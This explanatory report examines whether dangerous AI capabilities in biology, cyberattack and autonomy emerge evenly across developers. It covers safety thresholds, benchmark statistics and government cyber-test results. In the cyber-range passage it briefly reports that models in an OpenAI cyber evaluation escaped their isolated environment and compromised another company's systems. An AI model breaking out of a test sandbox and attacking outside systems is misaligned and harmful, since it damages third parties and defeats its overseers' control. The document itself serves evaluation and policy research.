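# Uneven hazardous capabilities across AI developers: biology, cyberattack and autonomy

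## What are hazardous capabilities, and what would it mean for them to be uneven?

A hazardous capability is a skill in an AI model that could contribute to severe harm, either through a person's misuse of the model or through the model's own undirected actions. Frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most generally capable of the day, test for such skills and publish policies on what they will do when they find them. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The dangers these policies cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and AI that does AI research without people.

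Several current proposals would stop the training of new models once a model becomes too capable. How well such a rule works depends partly on whether dangerous skills appear together in every company's models or separately.

### The three domains

Biology covers a model's ability to help with work on dangerous organisms. For example, a model might help a person with no laboratory training write an experimental plan that would work. Testers usually combine biology with chemistry, and many policies group both with radiological and nuclear weapons under the initials CBRN. Cyberattack covers finding and using weaknesses in computer systems, as when a model reads a program's code and spots a flaw that an intruder could exploit.

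Autonomy means doing long tasks without supervision, such as completing a software project that would take an engineer a full day. It includes AI research, and it is the domain that companies define most differently. In the policies that METR compared, Microsoft sets a high level of "advanced autonomy" at several days' worth of a person's general work. OpenAI has a threshold only for AI self-improvement, and lists long-range autonomy and self-replication as matters for further research. Meta has no autonomy threshold and treats automated AI research as something that might strengthen other skills. The harm from autonomy is mostly indirect because, according to Amazon's policy, automated research could speed up the development of models that are dangerous in biology or cyberattack. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports on a two-day workshop where 20 specialists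 reached general agreement on two thresholds for automated AI research, so thresholds in this domain have some support outside the companies.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, counts a skill as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on the way to a harmful outcome. Cyberattacks happen entirely on computers, so a capable model can do most of the work, but in biology a person still needs materials, equipment and practice. These physical obstacles are a good reason to expect cyber danger to arrive first. They cannot explain why one developer's models would be ahead of another's, because they are the same whichever company's model the person uses.

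### What the tests measure

Knowledge questions are the easiest test to run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing of more than 30 models, describes two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. Specialists with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. The best models passed the biology specialists in 2024 and were up to 60% ahead by 2025. With that many questions, chance moves a score by only about three percentage points, so a set like this can detect fairly small differences between two developers' models, but it can't show whether anyone could act on the answers. The Institute also sets longer written tasks, in which a model writes a full laboratory protocol and graders score its feasibility out of ten. It had some of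 the protocols tried in a laboratory to check the grading.

In agent tasks, testers give the model tools and a goal, then count how often it succeeds. In cyber tests the goal is often a "capture-the-flag" puzzle, in which the model must recover a hidden string from a deliberately weakened program. Agent tasks can show that a model that answers every question about a job may still be unable to do it. In one of the Institute's biology tasks, for example, models could find the components of a standard laboratory design in online databases but struggled to assemble them. The weakness of agent tasks is that results are sensitive to elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, token budget and tuning that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. On SWE-bench, a public set of software-repair problems, the best outside tooling raised the average success rate by almost 40% over minimally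 equipped models in late 2024. A developer with good tools for one domain can therefore look stronger there than its underlying model is.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where a model must carry out a multi-step attack. Unlike separate puzzles, it tests whether the model can keep a plan going from one stage to the next. CSIS cautions that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or real crises. A poor score on a range is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

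A time horizon puts many tasks on one scale by measuring the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, and testers calculate the horizon from the model's results. On the Institute's cyber tasks, the horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months or faster. Time horizons are more useful for comparing dates than domains, because an hour of a biologist's work and an hour of a programmer's may not be equally hard for a model. They also depend on the experts' estimates and cannot be measured beyond the longest tasks in the set.

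Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it, and uplift trials come closest to answering the question policymakers care about. The Institute found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, those odds would mean that a little over half of the model group did. Writing a protocol doesn't show that someone could carry it out, however. CSIS compares this result with a laboratory trial of 153 participants, which found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. A trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and newer models have come out since. Because uplift trials are slow and need many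 people, they are poorly suited to ranking a dozen models against each other.

The Institute's charts mostly follow the best model so far in each domain, and its staff say they do not mean to compare developers. A smooth rising line for cyber and another for biology might both come from one company's models, or from several companies that led at different times.

### Thresholds, triggers and halts

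A capability threshold is a stated level of skill in one domain at which a developer or a rule requires a response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes its ideal form as a pair of conditions. If a measurable sign of risk passes a set level, a measurable sign of protection must reach a matching level, and if it cannot, the company pauses development or deployment.

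OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three domains. High in cybersecurity means, among other things, that a model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical means that it can attack hardened systems without human help. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model at High needs both security controls and protections against misuse in biology, but only security controls in self-improvement. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

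Other companies set different thresholds. In biology, OpenAI compared the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon compared it with existing research and tools such as internet search. The same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted had thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research but none yet for cyberattack. Announcements that one company's model has crossed a threshold and another's has not are therefore weak evidence about which model is more capable.

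The policies also don't bind companies tightly. METR found that eight of the twelve include conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria from established risk management. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, partly because of wording such as "may consider" at the points where a company would have to pause.

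Here, a halt is a required stop to some or all frontier training. A restriction on release is weaker, because the developer can go on using the model internally. OpenAI has voluntarily done both. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions pauses in internal training and, separately, the decision to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for a government power to block deployment, which is a restriction on release. The difference is largest for autonomy, where an unreleased model could still speed up research on its successor.

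A single-domain trigger is a rule that takes effect when a model crosses the threshold in any one domain. OpenAI applied something close to one in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. The pause applied only to OpenAI. The Hugging Face break-in was a second reason for the new controls, so this is not a clean example of a single-domain trigger.

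A trigger that binds several developers needs a shared threshold, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires each large developer to publish thresholds of its own choosing, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks each signatory to define its own tiers of risk. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed five principles for legislation. Under the fifth, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the authorities could block a model's training or deployment when its capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress in safeguards. That would stop the developer whose model had passed the limit. Unevenness would matter most under a stricter rule that stopped everyone's training once any developer passed the limit.

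### Three meanings of "uneven"

People use "uneven" for three different situations. The table below illustrates them with invented figures for the month in which each of two developers' models would first cross a shared threshold if nobody halted anything.

| Domain | Developer A | Developer B | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | month 2 | month 10 | B trails by 8 months |
| Autonomy | month 6 | month 8 | B trails by 2 months |
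| Biology | month 12 | month 9 | A trails by 3 months |

A rank reversal occurs when one developer leads a rival in one domain and trails it in another, both by more than measurement error. Here A leads in cyberattack and B leads in biology, so neither is ahead overall. But if testers can place each date only to within two months either way, A's lead in cyberattack is still clear, while B's lead in biology might not be real.

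Lags can also differ across domains when one developer leads in all of them. A lag is the number of months between a leading model reaching a level and another developer's model matching it. If B reached the biology threshold in month 15 instead of month 9, A would lead in all three domains, by eight months in one and by two or three in the others. A prediction of when B would catch up in autonomy, based on A's cyber lead, would then be wrong by half a year.

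Finally, one developer's models may cross the thresholds for different domains at different times, as A's do in months 2, 6 and 12. Even if B's models crossed each threshold in the same month as A's, the first and last crossings would still be ten months apart. CSIS concludes that "models do not evenly become more dangerous across domains". Its evidence supports this last pattern, which could occur even if all developers crossed each threshold at the same time.

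### Two views of where the skill comes from

On one view hazardous skill is a by-product of general ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a strong version of it. Most of what a modern model can do, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues, comes from one simple process, which is training a very large predictor on a very large body of data. Other methods mostly harness what that process has produced. His measure of progress is how well the model predicts text that it has not seen:

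L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. L is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, with striking ability in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. If this is right, models from two developers that predict equally well should have roughly equal hazardous skills, and a shared limit on general ability would achieve much of what separate limits would. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes basing common thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations.

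The opposing view is that skill depends on what each developer chooses to train. CSIS points out that training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding, and each company decides how far to push them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the new measure but describes it as essentially pretraining loss, the model's error at the end of its first phase of training. The measure therefore leaves out anything a company adds later, such as months of practice on cyber tasks. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

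Pachocki accepts that later training brings out a model's abilities, and his critics can accept that a better predictor gives that training more to work with. They disagree about how much the effect of later training varies between companies. OpenAI's figures cannot settle this, because they describe a single company whose predictor and later training improved over the same years. Pachocki also concedes that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. So even on his account, the general measure can be used to anticipate new abilities, but not the domain they will fall in.

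Which of these views is right matters for a halt rule. If general ability determines every hazardous capability, the fact that A crossed the cyber threshold in month 2 is good evidence that B is close behind and that A is close to the biology threshold, so a trigger in one domain can reasonably cover the others. If training choices matter most, the same halt stops B eight months before its models would be dangerous in cyberattack, and the cyber result is weak evidence of when any developer will reach the biology threshold. A halt can also come too late if the rule tests the wrong domain. With the dates in the table, a rule that tested only biology would let A train for seven months past the cyber threshold before B's models triggered it.

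## Do AI capabilities rise together?

If hazardous skill is mostly a by-product of general ability, a model's results on one kind of test should largely predict its results on every other kind. Few people outside the companies can run the same biology or cyber tests on every developer's models, so researchers have mostly checked this prediction on public tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, using rank correlation, principal component analysis and item response theory. Across several years of models, abilities clearly do rise together. The link is considerably weaker among models released at about the same time, the ones a halt rule would have to compare. The evidence on hazardous skills comes mostly from multiple-choice questions.

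### The same models in two rankings

Rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree about the order of the same models. To calculate it, rank the models from best to worst on each test and take the difference d between each model's two positions. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models take a mathematics test and a coding test. The top two on mathematics swap places on coding, the bottom two also swap, and the middle one stays third. Four models' ranks differ by 1 between the tests and the fifth's doesn't change, so the sum of squared differences, Σ d², is 4 and Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average.

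Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, calculated the correlation between every pair of tests in a set from its public database. It used ranks instead of raw scores because scores bunch together near the top once a test becomes easy. The median correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or "other") and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

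Epoch AI counts 17 tests in its summary but 15 in its description of the method, and calls 0.73 a median in one and an average in the other. The description also gives 0.68 and 0.79 in the reverse order, which would mean that tests of the same kind agreed less than tests of different kinds. The summary's order is much more plausible.

If scores on both tests followed a bell curve, two models picked at random would swap order between the tests about one time in four at a correlation of 0.68, and about one time in five at 0.79. Many of those swaps would involve models too close in skill for the swap to count as a rank reversal. None of Epoch AI's categories is specifically about biology or cyberattack. Some pairs of tests had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are imprecise.

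### From many tests to a few components

Principal component analysis looks at all the tests at once. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescale each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that every test counts equally. Next, find the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible when you multiply each model's scores by them and add up the results. That weighted sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that spreads the models out most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is

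share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The first principal component would explain 8% of the variance in scores on twelve unrelated tests, and 54% on twelve tests that correlate at 0.5. When this share is large and every test has a positive weight, researchers call the component a general factor, meaning a single dimension that explains most of the differences between models.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave an early estimate using 12 ability tests. Among 26 chat models, the average correlation between tests was 0.675. At that correlation, the formula predicts that the first component explains 70% of the variance, and the measured share was 71%. In tests of human intelligence, the first component usually explains 40% to 60%.

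In Epoch AI's late-2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component explained only about half the variance in benchmark scores. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores each. The component's main weights were all positive, between 0.19 and 0.30, so models that scored high on it tended to do well on almost all the benchmarks.

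Epoch AI then compared each component with those from random data of the same shape. The first clearly stood out, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The second component had positive weights on tests of computer use and office work by agents, and negative weights on tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI called the pattern "Claudiness" and took it as a sign of Anthropic's training priorities.

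Many models had no scores on many of the tests, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the most similar cases. This probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are. Even so, it matters that one developer's models stand out on agent tasks, because these are the public tests closest to autonomy.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question together. In its basic form, the probability of a right answer is

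P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is ability, b is difficulty, and a is discrimination, or how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. For a test-taker one unit above the difficulty, P is 73% if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this curve to the overall scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both of their tests. The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense language test, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method, and the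 version described in Epoch AI's overview combines 41 tests. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics.

The single ability number predicts autonomy fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Among 18 individual tests with enough data, the median test explained 62%. The ability number and METR's measure may agree partly because they use similar statistics. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that METR's measure is also an application of item response theory. The main difference is that METR ties its scale to human working time.

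The same formula can also measure specialisation. It predicts each model's score on each test from the model's general ability, and the gap between the real and predicted scores is the model's domain-specific deviation. On SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. For tests with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average, leaving about a fifth for specialisation and measurement noise combined.

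*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures for the abilities behind test scores, using more than 4,000 open models that had taken the same six tests. A structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each test best predicted held-out answers. It gave a right answer a higher predicted probability of being right than a wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. Larger models usually did better, but gains on one test sometimes came with losses on another. Many of these models are modified copies of a few originals, and the results may not apply to frontier developers.

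### How a wide range of dates raises the correlation

All of these analyses mix models from different years, and that alone raises the correlations. Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests equals its general ability plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between the tests is then

r = V / (V + 1)

where V is the variance of general ability among the models in the sample. If the sample runs from weak old models to strong new ones, V might be 9, and the tests correlate at 0.9. Among contemporaries, V might be only 1, and the correlation falls to 0.5. The tests are the same in both cases and work in the same way. But two randomly chosen models would swap order about one time in seven in the wide sample, and one time in three among the contemporaries (again assuming bell curves).

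"Noise" here means everything except general ability, including real specialisation. A developer's strengths can therefore be hidden in a sample that spans six years but easy to see among models released in the same quarter. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures. The METR time horizons in its database run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Another test in the database covers only models released since December 2024, which are more likely to rank differently from one test to another.

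*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines how much of the general factor only reflects the passage of time. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and kept only how far each model stood above or below the line. On five tests and 19 models, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The average correlation was 0.71 afterwards, which Krakauer compares with 0.82 before. But the 0.82 seems to come from a wider set of eight tests. A first component of 90% on five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.87, so the correlation probably fell by more than the paper suggests.

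Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard of open models. The average rank correlation between the tasks was 0.64, and it fell to a moderate 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that model size predicted.

Kearns also found that a single factor explained 72% of the shared variance in a standard analysis, but two factors explained 41% and 36% when the analysis allowed for S-shaped scores and corrected for model size. A version with S-shaped scores but no size correction gave almost the same split, so the number of factors seems to depend heavily on the curve the analyst chooses.

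### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that general ability explained almost everything while companies were all building larger models in the same way, but explains less now that they specialise. Krakauer bases this on a first component calculated separately for four periods, using tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and code writing.

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
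|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The 64% is the most striking figure but also the least reliable, because it comes from only four models, which Krakauer says are too few for a significance test. In the paper's check on the previous period, Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to destroy any real connection between the tests, and the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. This would happen by chance more often with four models. The newest models also score close to the maximum on several of these tests, so the remaining differences between them are mostly noise. That would make a general factor appear to shrink even if no company had specialised.

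A comparison that uses a fifth test and seven models in each period is better evidence. In that comparison, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the middle two periods. Krakauer argues that dates can't explain the fall because models within a period are only months apart. But the earlier period is thirteen months long and the later one is six, and the longer span should by itself give a higher share. Part of the fall may be real, but the data can't show how much.

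Krakauer also examined the correlations between tests after removing the general factor. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24. The five tests had almost equal weights in the general factor, so once it is removed, each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and the average correlation has to be about −0.25. The negative correlations are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear for the trade-offs between skills that Krakauer infers from them. It is more informative that competition mathematics remained positively correlated with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with code writing.

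The ADeLe Team, whose own method rates tasks and models on 18 capabilities defined in advance, objects to using factor methods to find abilities. These methods detect differences between models, so a skill that every model of a generation has, or that none has, doesn't appear as a factor. This would explain why some studies have found one factor in language models and others two or three, since each used its own models and tests.

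The objection is especially important for hazardous skills. If no model can yet attack a hardened network, the scores don't reflect that ability, and the correlations can't show whether it will appear in every developer's models at once or in one company's models a year before the others.

### Deep and contingent explanations

The first component shows that abilities have risen together, but not why. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and a developer has to work on each one, but they rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers have the money to provide them.

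The deep and contingent worlds would produce much the same table of scores. If every developer's budget doubled each year and was always split equally among mathematics, coding and vision, all three skills would improve every year. Developers with larger budgets would do better at all three, and principal component analysis would find one large general factor, even if mathematics training did nothing for coding. To tell the worlds apart, you would need to know what happens when a developer stops funding one skill. That skill would keep improving with the rest in the deep world and stall in the contingent one. Correlations can't show this because they reflect only the choices developers actually made.

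Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for over a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence explained this. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. Krakauer's paper recounts the debate and distinguishes the statistical fact of a general factor from the claim that it has a single cause.

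Past AI systems offer evidence both for and against capabilities rising together. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then did better than specialised programs at many language tasks. Anthropic worked hard on coding agents, and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this pattern "Claudiness" and regards it as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, in which capabilities rise together only because developers work on each of them. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, but it isn't decisive, since the skills models gain from such data might still carry over widely to other tasks.

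Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be to see whether an unusual skill that no developer has trained for follows the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what the models were trained on. A rise in hazardous biology knowledge would not settle the question. Companies have little commercial reason to teach it, but they do have reasons to teach ordinary biology and chemistry, which overlap with it.

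### Where hazardous knowledge fits

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the most widely used public test of dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its four-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They ask about knowledge that is related or preliminary to dangerous information, so that the test does not spread that information. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to put the facts together into a sequence of steps.

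In the same year, Ren and colleagues compared models' general ability with their safety scores on tests of weaponisation risk. Models with greater general ability tended to have lower safety scores, as the by-product view predicts. The study covered chat models from early 2024, which varied widely in size and were mostly far below today's frontier.

The strongest models have since outscored human specialists on these questions. By the summer of 2026, the best scores were about 88% in biology and 81% in chemistry, compared with 61% and 43% for specialists. Scores can still differ widely among the models that companies compare, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives chemistry scores from 58.6% to 78.2%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of the coding model CWM, looks more closely at four open-weight models. Its ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

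| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 76.5% ± 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 73.3% ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 65.9% ± 4.6 |
| CWM | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 64.6% ± 4.5 |

The models rank in the same order in biology and chemistry, so the rank correlation is 1. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the top two are level in biology and the bottom two are nearly level in chemistry. The gaps between models also vary by subject. Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, is three points behind Llama 4 Maverick in biology but more than ten behind in chemistry. The two coding models score lowest in both subjects, which suggests that a focus on code can leave a model weaker in science than its rivals, though four models are too few to rule out other reasons.

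Developers can also deliberately weaken the link between hazardous knowledge and general ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a method for removing knowledge from a trained model that lowered its WMDP scores while largely preserving its general abilities. However closely hazardous knowledge and general ability were correlated in past models, a model's general score is an unreliable guide to its hazardous knowledge if nobody knows whether its developer tried to separate them.

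In September 2026 researchers published a version of Epoch AI's index that gives each model four ability scores instead of one. They called the four axes abstract puzzle-solving (or fluid intelligence), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The WMDP biology and chemistry questions fell on the scientific axis, along with other hard science and mathematics tests. Long tasks in software and remote work fell on the agentic axis. A model can therefore be ahead of a rival in knowledge of dangerous biology and behind it in autonomous work. Four axes also predicted held-out scores much better than one.

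The result depends on strong assumptions, because the researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, or about six for each test-taker. When they fitted the four axes without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. To make the runs agree, they had to assume that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and that a new model in a family will probably be better than the one before it. Some of the common rise in the result therefore comes from the second assumption. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis, although the positions of frontier models did not change.

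It is also unclear whether the axes separate subjects or kinds of test. WMDP is a quiz, and it falls on the same axis as other science quizzes. A biology task that required a model to use tools over many hours might well fall on the agentic axis with software work. If so, the finding shows that answering questions and doing long tasks are partly separate abilities, but is not evidence that biology and autonomy are separate as hazards.

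*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that models can solve some tests on biological sequences using simple statistics, such as the length of a sequence. The same test may therefore measure real skill in one model and pattern-matching in another.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) measured functional biosecurity risk in 32 models from the biological sequences they produced. A model's skill at producing valid sequences was a much better guide to this risk (a correlation of 0.82) than how often it refused requests (−0.05), and adjusting for refusals hardly changed the 0.82 figure. A sequence probably has to be valid before it can count as hazardous, so part of that correlation may be built into the measure. Because producing valid sequences is itself a biological skill, the result can't show whether a model that is strong in general will be strong in hazardous biology.

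## Which developers lead in cyberattack capability?

Outsiders can compare developers better on cyberattack capability than on most hazardous capabilities, because two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have run the same tests on several companies' models. In the results they published between April and July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest models. The two companies were about level on short puzzles, but Anthropic was well ahead at turning known software flaws into working attacks. Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, were mostly four to seven months behind.

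### Anthropic and OpenAI in the British tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out later that month. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. On the expert-level tasks in AISI's 95-task suite, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The older GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about half the time.

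AISI usually makes five attempts at each expert task, and all four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts, or 21 tasks. If that is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. Two such scores would typically differ by about six points by chance, so the 2.8-point gap is no evidence that either model is better. Mythos Preview's score changed by more than this gap between AISI's two sets of results.

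AISI's main cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts. Neither model finished Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an industrial control system. Both got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial equipment.

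The comparison changed when Anthropic gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These results favour Anthropic, but ten attempts are too few to show a clear lead. If the two models were equally good at The Last Ones, nine successes between them would split at least as unevenly as six to three more than a third of the time. Cooling Tower is slightly better evidence because GPT-5.5 had never finished it, but if GPT-5.5 also had ten attempts, equally good models would produce that result in Anthropic's favour about one time in ten.

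AISI's longest puzzles don't distinguish Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5 either. Six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

According to The Decoder, AISI takes GPT-5.5's results as a sign that attack skill comes from general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Two companies reaching almost the same level in the same month is what one would expect if AISI is right. However, the range results AISI published with its first Mythos Preview report covered nine models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, so they can't show where Google or any other developer stood.

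### When is a gap larger than chance?

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a standard error with almost every score, so readers can check which gaps between models are real. CAISI turned off the American models' outer safeguards, which would otherwise have blocked some of the tasks.

Two of its tests cover cyberattack. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and a model earns partial credit for each of 16 stages on the way to a full attack. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 hard capture-the-flag puzzles. Another two tests, SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, cover ordinary software work. PortBench is a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language.

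| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 21.4 ± 0.9 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| PortBench | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |

The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves a score. To compare two models, divide the gap between their scores by the standard error of the gap:

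z = (x₁ − x₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the scores and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 57.2 − 40.7 = 16.5 points, with a standard error of √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.56, so z is about 10.6. On the capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5.5 leads by 70.5 − 65.6 = 4.9 points, with a standard error of √(2.7² + 2.8²), or about 3.89, so z is about 1.3.

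Anthropic's lead in exploit development is real, because it is ten standard errors and two equally good models would almost never differ by that much. OpenAI's lead on the puzzles is 1.3 standard errors and may be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The results therefore do not show that the ranking reverses between the two tests, even though each model comes first on one.

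The formula may overstate the error on the puzzles, because both models attempted the same ones and some were probably hard for both. Comparing the models puzzle by puzzle would remove the effect of that shared difficulty and might show that GPT-5.5's small lead is real.

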